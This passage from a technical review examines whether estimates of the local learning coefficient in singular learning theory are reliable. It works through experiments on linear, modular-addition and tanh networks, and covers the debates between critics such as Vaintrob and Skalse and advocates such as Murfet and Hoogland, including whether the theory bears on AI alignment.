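| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD's estimates were also too low for third and fourth powers, wherever it returned a number. They were mostly in the right order. The experiments cover ten different exact values, and SGLD reversed three of the 45 possible pairs. In one of these, the true values were 0.188 and 0.150, and the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093.

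These networks are unusual, and the experiment used a single fixed sampler setting, which may itself explain much of the error. With five layers, the loss near the origin grows roughly as the 62nd power of the distance, so it is practically zero until the parameters have moved quite far. At the chosen step size, 10,000 steps of random noise would move each parameter by only about 0.3, so better tuning might help a lot. But the experiment shows that SGLD estimates can be off by a factor of four in a nonlinear network, and the error is in the same direction as at the special points of the benchmark.

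Modular addition gave more encouraging results. The task is to find the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a prime p. At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, a team estimated the coefficient in trained networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons. The estimates grew almost exactly linearly with p, as theory predicted for an idealized network. They were close to 8p, about twice the theoretical 4p for a network that solves the task with a single circuit. The team suggested the networks were effectively using at least two circuits.

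The team also trained networks on random operation tables, which can only be memorized. The learning coefficient estimates for these networks grew quadratically with p, and up to p = 25 they matched the number of memorized examples apart from a constant offset. The estimates clearly differed between the two kinds of solution, even though the absolute values for modular addition were uncertain by a factor of two.

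*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a formula for the same task in networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Each of the K hidden units has 3p weights, but one direction per unit is redundant because scaling the unit's output weights can cancel a scaling of its input weights. This leaves K(3p − 1) effective directions, so λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The estimates grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts.

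However, this is an easy test to pass. The network has 3pK weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 3pK/2. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and the regular value is 81,408. Using half the parameter count would therefore predict nearly the same straight lines. Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value for generic solutions, and say that trained networks may have lower coefficients.

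The two studies also report different effects of width. The hackathon team expected the learning coefficient to be nearly independent of network size and found only a slight increase, while Cullen and colleagues predicted and found proportional growth. Both could be right because the architectures differ, but the results can't be combined into one confirmation of the estimator.

### New formulas and bounds

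In January 2025, Aoyagi published exact learning coefficients for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit is either off or linear, so the problem can be divided into linear pieces. The formula divides the hidden units into groups and adds up the linear-network coefficients of the groups. Aoyagi also covered networks with a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, which simplifies the analysis. The results would allow a version of the 2024 test in shallow ReLU networks, but they don't cover attention or several nonlinear layers.

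*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds on the learning coefficient λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations such as swish. Suppose the network has one input, one output and ten hidden units, and the target function is zero. To find the bound, add the powers that appear in the activation's Taylor series, from lowest to highest, until the total reaches ten, the number of hidden units. For swish, the powers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The first three add up to 7, and the remaining 3 is half of the fourth, so it takes 3.5 powers to reach ten. The bound on λ is half that number, or 1.75, compared with 10 for a regular model with the same 20 weights.

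For networks with one input, the upper bound agrees with the known exact values. With more inputs it can be loose. In the eight-parameter linear network with a target of zero, it gives 2, while the exact value is 1.5. The bound can show that an estimate is too high, as with the RMSProp version at generic points, but not that one is too low, which is the more common problem with plain SGLD.

### Estimates in the middle of training

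All these comparisons are made at minima or at the end of training. Researchers who follow a transformer through training also estimate the LLC at checkpoints that aren't minima, where there is no exact value to recover.

The LLC estimator can fail when the sampler starts away from a minimum. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and the sampler starts at w = 0. With nβ = 22 and a weak pull toward the start (γ = 1), a sampler that runs long enough will settle near w = 1, where the loss is lower. The estimator then returns about −21.5, although the LLC at the minimum is 1/2 and no true LLC can be negative. A stronger pull or a shorter run would prevent this, but the estimate would then depend on those settings.

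The hackathon team reduced the problem by letting the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient at its starting point. Their estimates followed the change from memorization to generalization, but were more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at minima are. Furman and Lau used a cleaner solution when they tracked the rank of linear networks. At each checkpoint, they replaced the training labels with the network's current outputs, so the current weights are optimal. The LLC is then well defined, but it describes the function the network computes at that checkpoint rather than the task it is being trained on. Hoogland and colleagues kept the real training loss in their study of transformers, so this solution doesn't justify the LLC values they estimated mid-training.

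## What do skeptics say the match does not show, and how do advocates reply?

Some of the skeptics' objections would stand even if the estimator were perfect. Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the estimated LLC usually doesn't reflect a singularity, though it may be a good measurement of something else. Joar Skalse argues that even the exact coefficient wouldn't explain why neural networks generalise to new data. Others doubt that knowing the coefficient would help align AI systems. Vaintrob's objection applies directly to linear networks, and one of its main examples is a linear network. The other two bear on the 2024 match only by implication, since they don't depend on the estimator's accuracy.

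### Does the estimate measure a singularity?

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts Watanabe's theorems. For any fixed network, the formulas become exact as the number of data points goes to infinity. Vaintrob objects that real networks may never get near that limit. He calls the correctness of SLT "true but boring" for realistic models because, in the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count.

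The limit also depends on exact equalities. In the eight-parameter linear network, a target of zero gives λ = 1.5. If the target instead has two singular values of 0.001, it has rank 2, so λ = 2. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along independent directions.) But a network that outputs zero is wrong by only about 0.001, a squared error of about one in a million. With far fewer than a million data points, the two targets look the same, and the estimator should behave roughly as if λ were still 1.5. Vaintrob argues more generally that almost any small change to a loss function removes its singularities, except for some that the architecture creates.

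The linear example is a two-layer network that learns to reproduce a trained weight matrix as a product of two matrices. LoRA methods similarly use products of thin matrices to adapt large models with fewer resources. For this network, an exact formula gives the Bayesian answer in terms of the trained matrix's singular values, so Vaintrob can compare it with SLT's prediction. The prediction requires some singular values to be exactly zero and n to be much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

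Trained weight matrices don't look like this. Vaintrob reports that most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, the values are:

| Position i | Singular value | Data points needed to notice it (about 1/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 101 | 0.0995 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

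Applying SLT here requires picking a cutoff and treating every smaller value as zero. If the cutoff comes after the 100th value, n must be far above 100 for the values kept to count as large, and far below 101 for the values dropped to count as zero. No n satisfies both conditions, and any other cutoff has the same problem. Vaintrob concludes that SLT gives even the wrong growth rate for the free energy in this case, but leaves out most of the calculation.

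The singular values in Furman and Lau's networks include exact zeros with a wide gap above them, which trained matrices lack. Random rank cuts produce the zeros, and drawing the matrix entries with variance one at every width makes most of the other singular values large. The match shows that the estimator works for targets with these properties, but it is little evidence of what the estimator would return for a power-law target.

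### A network that learns to output zero

In another post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob names two settings where it makes sense to read the estimate as the geometry of a singularity: highly symmetric tasks on linear models and shallow quadratic models, and models with very few parameters, perhaps around 20. Furman and Lau's networks seem to belong to the first group, so Vaintrob does not need to dispute their result.

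The post's example is a network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases, which has 256 weights and must output zero. Vaintrob took its exact coefficient to be 64, because setting the 128 output weights to zero leaves the other 128 free. The post splits the network's output into a series of polynomials of rising degree, whose contributions shrink so quickly that only the first few affect the loss at any realistic sample size n. Vaintrob therefore expected the estimate to grow as the square of log n, and the results of a sampling experiment matched this. By extrapolation, the estimate would reach 64 only with more data than the visible universe could supply.

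The figure of 64 was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD student at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out that the true coefficient is much lower. Vaintrob agreed and added that Watanabe had written to report the same mistake. Kurumadani's rule for networks with one input gives the correct value. The Taylor series of tanh contains only odd powers, and the first 11 of them, 1 + 3 + … + 21, add up to 121. The remaining 7 of the 128 units are 7/23 of the next power, so the coefficient λ is half of 11.3, or about 5.65.

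Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. If the estimate grows as the square of log n, lowering its final value from 64 to 5.65 divides the required log n by about 3.4. The number of data points required would then fall from 10⁸⁰ to about 10²⁴, which is still out of reach.

Gerraty also questioned how general the example is. If the hidden units are linear instead of tanh, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 1/2 for any number of them, so a wider network doesn't need more data to reach the limit. Gerraty cited similar results for softmax outputs and some ReLU networks. Vaintrob agreed about the linear case. The slow approach to the limit therefore depends on the activation function, and linear networks are an unusually favorable test case for the estimator.

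### Thermodynamics without singularities

Vaintrob's second case against the singular picture is modular addition, where mean-field methods from physics predict the outcome of Bayesian learning and experiments confirm the prediction. In this account, each neuron's input weights are drawn at random from one shared distribution. Individual neurons can be inaccurate because their errors average out across many neurons. To first order, the free energy comes from a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron, and no basin around a singularity controls it. That number is given by an integral and need not be rational, whereas a true learning coefficient always is.

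Such an account also implies that the estimate grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Cullen and colleagues measured such growth and explained it with an SLT formula, but their measurement is consistent with both explanations.

Vaintrob still sees value in the measurements. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery had estimated the coefficient for modular addition, and Vaintrob praises Timaeus's work on attention heads and susceptibilities in the 2025 post. The post describes the estimated LLC as a heat capacity, the rate at which a system's average energy rises with temperature. If loss is the energy and 1/(nβ) is the temperature, the average excess loss of λ/(nβ) rises by λ for each unit of temperature. Furman and Lau also identify the LLC with a heat capacity. A heat capacity exists whether or not a singularity produces it, so Vaintrob would like researchers to present these results as thermodynamics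 and not as confirmation of SLT.

The linear network test supports more than the thermodynamic reading, because a heat capacity measured by sampling in those networks came close to a number Aoyagi had derived from algebraic geometry. Vaintrob claims that this agreement is special to such cases.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, the advocates Chen and Murfet (2025) give their own account of what happens at finite precision. They break the distribution of text into patterns of decreasing strength, called modes, and prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes an "effective" distribution without those weaker modes, and the inverse temperature β sets the threshold. They say this helps explain why researchers get reliable estimates at parameters that aren't exact minima.

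A commenter suggested this paper to Vaintrob as a treatment of the same phenomenon. Vaintrob liked it but replied that it simplifies the training signal and still treats the loss landscape as pure geometry.

Chen and Murfet nevertheless concede part of the objection, since on their account the estimate isn't the learning coefficient of the true loss. Their approach also doesn't remove the difficulty with power laws. For the matrix in the table, roughly the first 22 singular values would matter at nβ = 22, and roughly the first 2,200 would matter at nβ = 2,200. The effective rank therefore depends on the setting, and no setting stands out as the right one.

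### Would the exact coefficient explain generalisation?

Skalse posted a criticism of SLT on LessWrong in November 2023, three months before the linear network test. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and most of them would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. The popular explanation from SLT is that Bayesian learning favors parameters with a low λ, that a low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalize. Skalse rejects the second step. λ depends on the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and some models have a map that can give complicated functions a lower λ than simple ones.

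Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training data consist of one point, f(1) = 1. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because around it the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function. The model would then be more likely to learn the more complicated function.

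The definition of λ doesn't support this. With a single data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five polynomial coefficients, and changing θ₁ changes that sum directly. At every solution the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other fourteen, so λ = 1/2 at all of them.

If the data instead cover enough values of x to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = 5/2 whatever the true polynomial is, and only the multiplicity m depends on it. A coefficient that is a product of k parameters adds k − 1 to m if its true value is zero, and nothing otherwise. This gives m = 11 for x⁴ and m = 7 for the constant 1.

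The full free energy formula subtracts (m − 1) log log n, so x⁴ has an advantage of 4 log log n. This grows far more slowly than the advantage from a lower λ would, but at a tolerated error of one in a million, it still makes the volume of nearly optimal parameters about 36,000 times larger for x⁴, before constant factors. The model may well have the bias Skalse describes, but the learning coefficient isn't the cause.

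Furman and Lau give a cleaner example in an appendix to the paper that reports the linear network test. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and computes

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the loss for learning f₁ is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 the loss for learning f₂ grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. At a tolerated error of 0.0001 (taking the squared difference between the functions as 1), about 56% of the range of w is good enough for the lookup table, but only about 0.1% is good enough for the identity.

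Furman and Lau therefore call the LLC a measure of complexity for a particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is meant to describe the task itself. They say it would be "tautological" to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. They add that their example feels contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think the LLC might be independent of the model in some way for neural networks, and leave this to future work.

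Murfet answered Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how models with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, given that classical criteria penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Any answer must include facts about neural networks, and in 2023 SLT had few: coefficients for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming theorem on deep linear networks. Murfet considered these far from enough.

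Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also accepted that some writing about SLT on LessWrong had led readers to think the theory explained more than it did, and saw its main value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. They still disagreed about how much SLT contributes to the second question. Watanabe proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, so Murfet thinks the problem is to explain why λ is low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse thinks studying the parameter-function map directly is more promising. In Skalse's account, this map assigns far more of the parameter space to simple functions, and gradient descent behaves much like drawing parameters at random until some fit the data. Skalse expects a low λ to go with simplicity in real networks too, but says that anyone who assumes this no longer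 needs SLT for the explanation.

In deep linear networks, Aoyagi's theorem provides much of the missing connection between the learning coefficient, λ, and simplicity. A natural measure of simplicity is the rank of the target. For a two-layer network with all widths equal to 100, λ is 3,750 at rank 0, 4,687.5 at rank 50 and 5,000 at rank 100. Furman and Lau also calculated λ for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that it falls with depth, although the parameter count rises. Simpler targets do have lower coefficients in the two-layer example, but this follows from the theorem and does not depend on whether the sampler works.

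### Symmetry and universality

Hoogland gave a different reply to Skalse, arguing that the polynomial model's symmetries are much the same everywhere, unlike a neural network's. In a ReLU network with one input, the function is a chain of straight segments. If two neighboring segments line up, the function no longer bends at the breakpoint between them, and that breakpoint can move along the line without changing the function until it meets the next one. This freedom exists only where the function has become simpler. Hoogland expects the same of other building blocks of algorithms, so that simplicity in general affects the shape of the loss landscape.

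This draws on an analogy with universality in physics, where very different materials behave alike near a critical point because they share symmetries. If neural networks are universal in this sense, most details of the parameter-function map won't matter. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on which computer runs the programs, but changing the computer shifts it by at most a constant. Hoogland conjectured that coefficients in different architectures have a similar relationship, though nobody in the exchange offered a proof.

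Skalse agreed that simpler functions probably are more degenerate in neural networks, but doubted that the details of the parameter-function map can be ignored. Convolutional and fully connected networks generalise in noticeably different ways, as do LSTMs (an older kind of sequence model) and transformers, and Skalse attributed these differences to the map.

Another commenter sketched a more concrete argument. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit, and this extra freedom lowers its coefficient. Data from narrow networks would then be easier for wider ones to learn. Skalse thought this could be made into a proof, but only by also assuming that small networks describe the real world well.

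### From a coefficient to alignment

Suppose two networks do equally well in training, but one has learned the rule its developers intended and the other a rule that agrees with it only on the training data. The loss doesn't distinguish them, but the learning coefficient might if the two solutions differ in degeneracy. In the AXRP interview *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet says that different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, and that the central question in SLT is why Bayesian learning might prefer one kind over another. *Patterning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the LLC "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives".

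The linear network test provides no evidence about such cases. Its inputs vary in every direction, so all optimal settings of a network's parameters compute the same matrix, and there are no rival solutions to distinguish. Watanabe's standard assumptions, as Furman and Lau list them, also require all optimal parameters to make the same predictions on the data distribution. Rival solutions that meet this condition can differ only on inputs outside that distribution, which are the inputs that matter most in the example of the two networks. The definition of λ doesn't refer to those inputs.

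A reliable coefficient would also show only which solution Bayesian learning favors, which is the lookup table in Furman and Lau's one-parameter model. Gradient descent may favor a different solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether SLT's geometric account predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Skalse, a critic, considers gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling, but Murfet, an advocate, suspected that the gap was bigger than Skalse thought.

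Skalse's worry about architecture also matters for safety. Skalse thinks differences between parameter-function maps are fairly likely to have a large effect on whether a model learns to pursue goals. If they do, a theory that omits them would miss something developers need to know.

One defender of Timaeus's research argued on LessWrong that experiments which confirm a fundamental theory support far more conclusions than isolated experiments do. On this view, the early work on small language models is valuable mainly because it validates SLT's basic claims, and it shouldn't be judged by the standards of ordinary empirical studies. This defence is vulnerable to Vaintrob's objection that if the measurements would come out the same without any singularities, they don't validate the part of the theory that is about singularities.

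In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues for theory by comparing AI to the steam engine, which engineers could not make safe without a science. The talk applies SLT to both interpreting trained models and alignment. A summary published with the talk says the theory "explains why neural networks generalize", a stronger claim than Murfet made in the exchange with Skalse.

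The founders of Resolution are more cautious, and expect SLT to supply the knobs for steering a model but not their settings.
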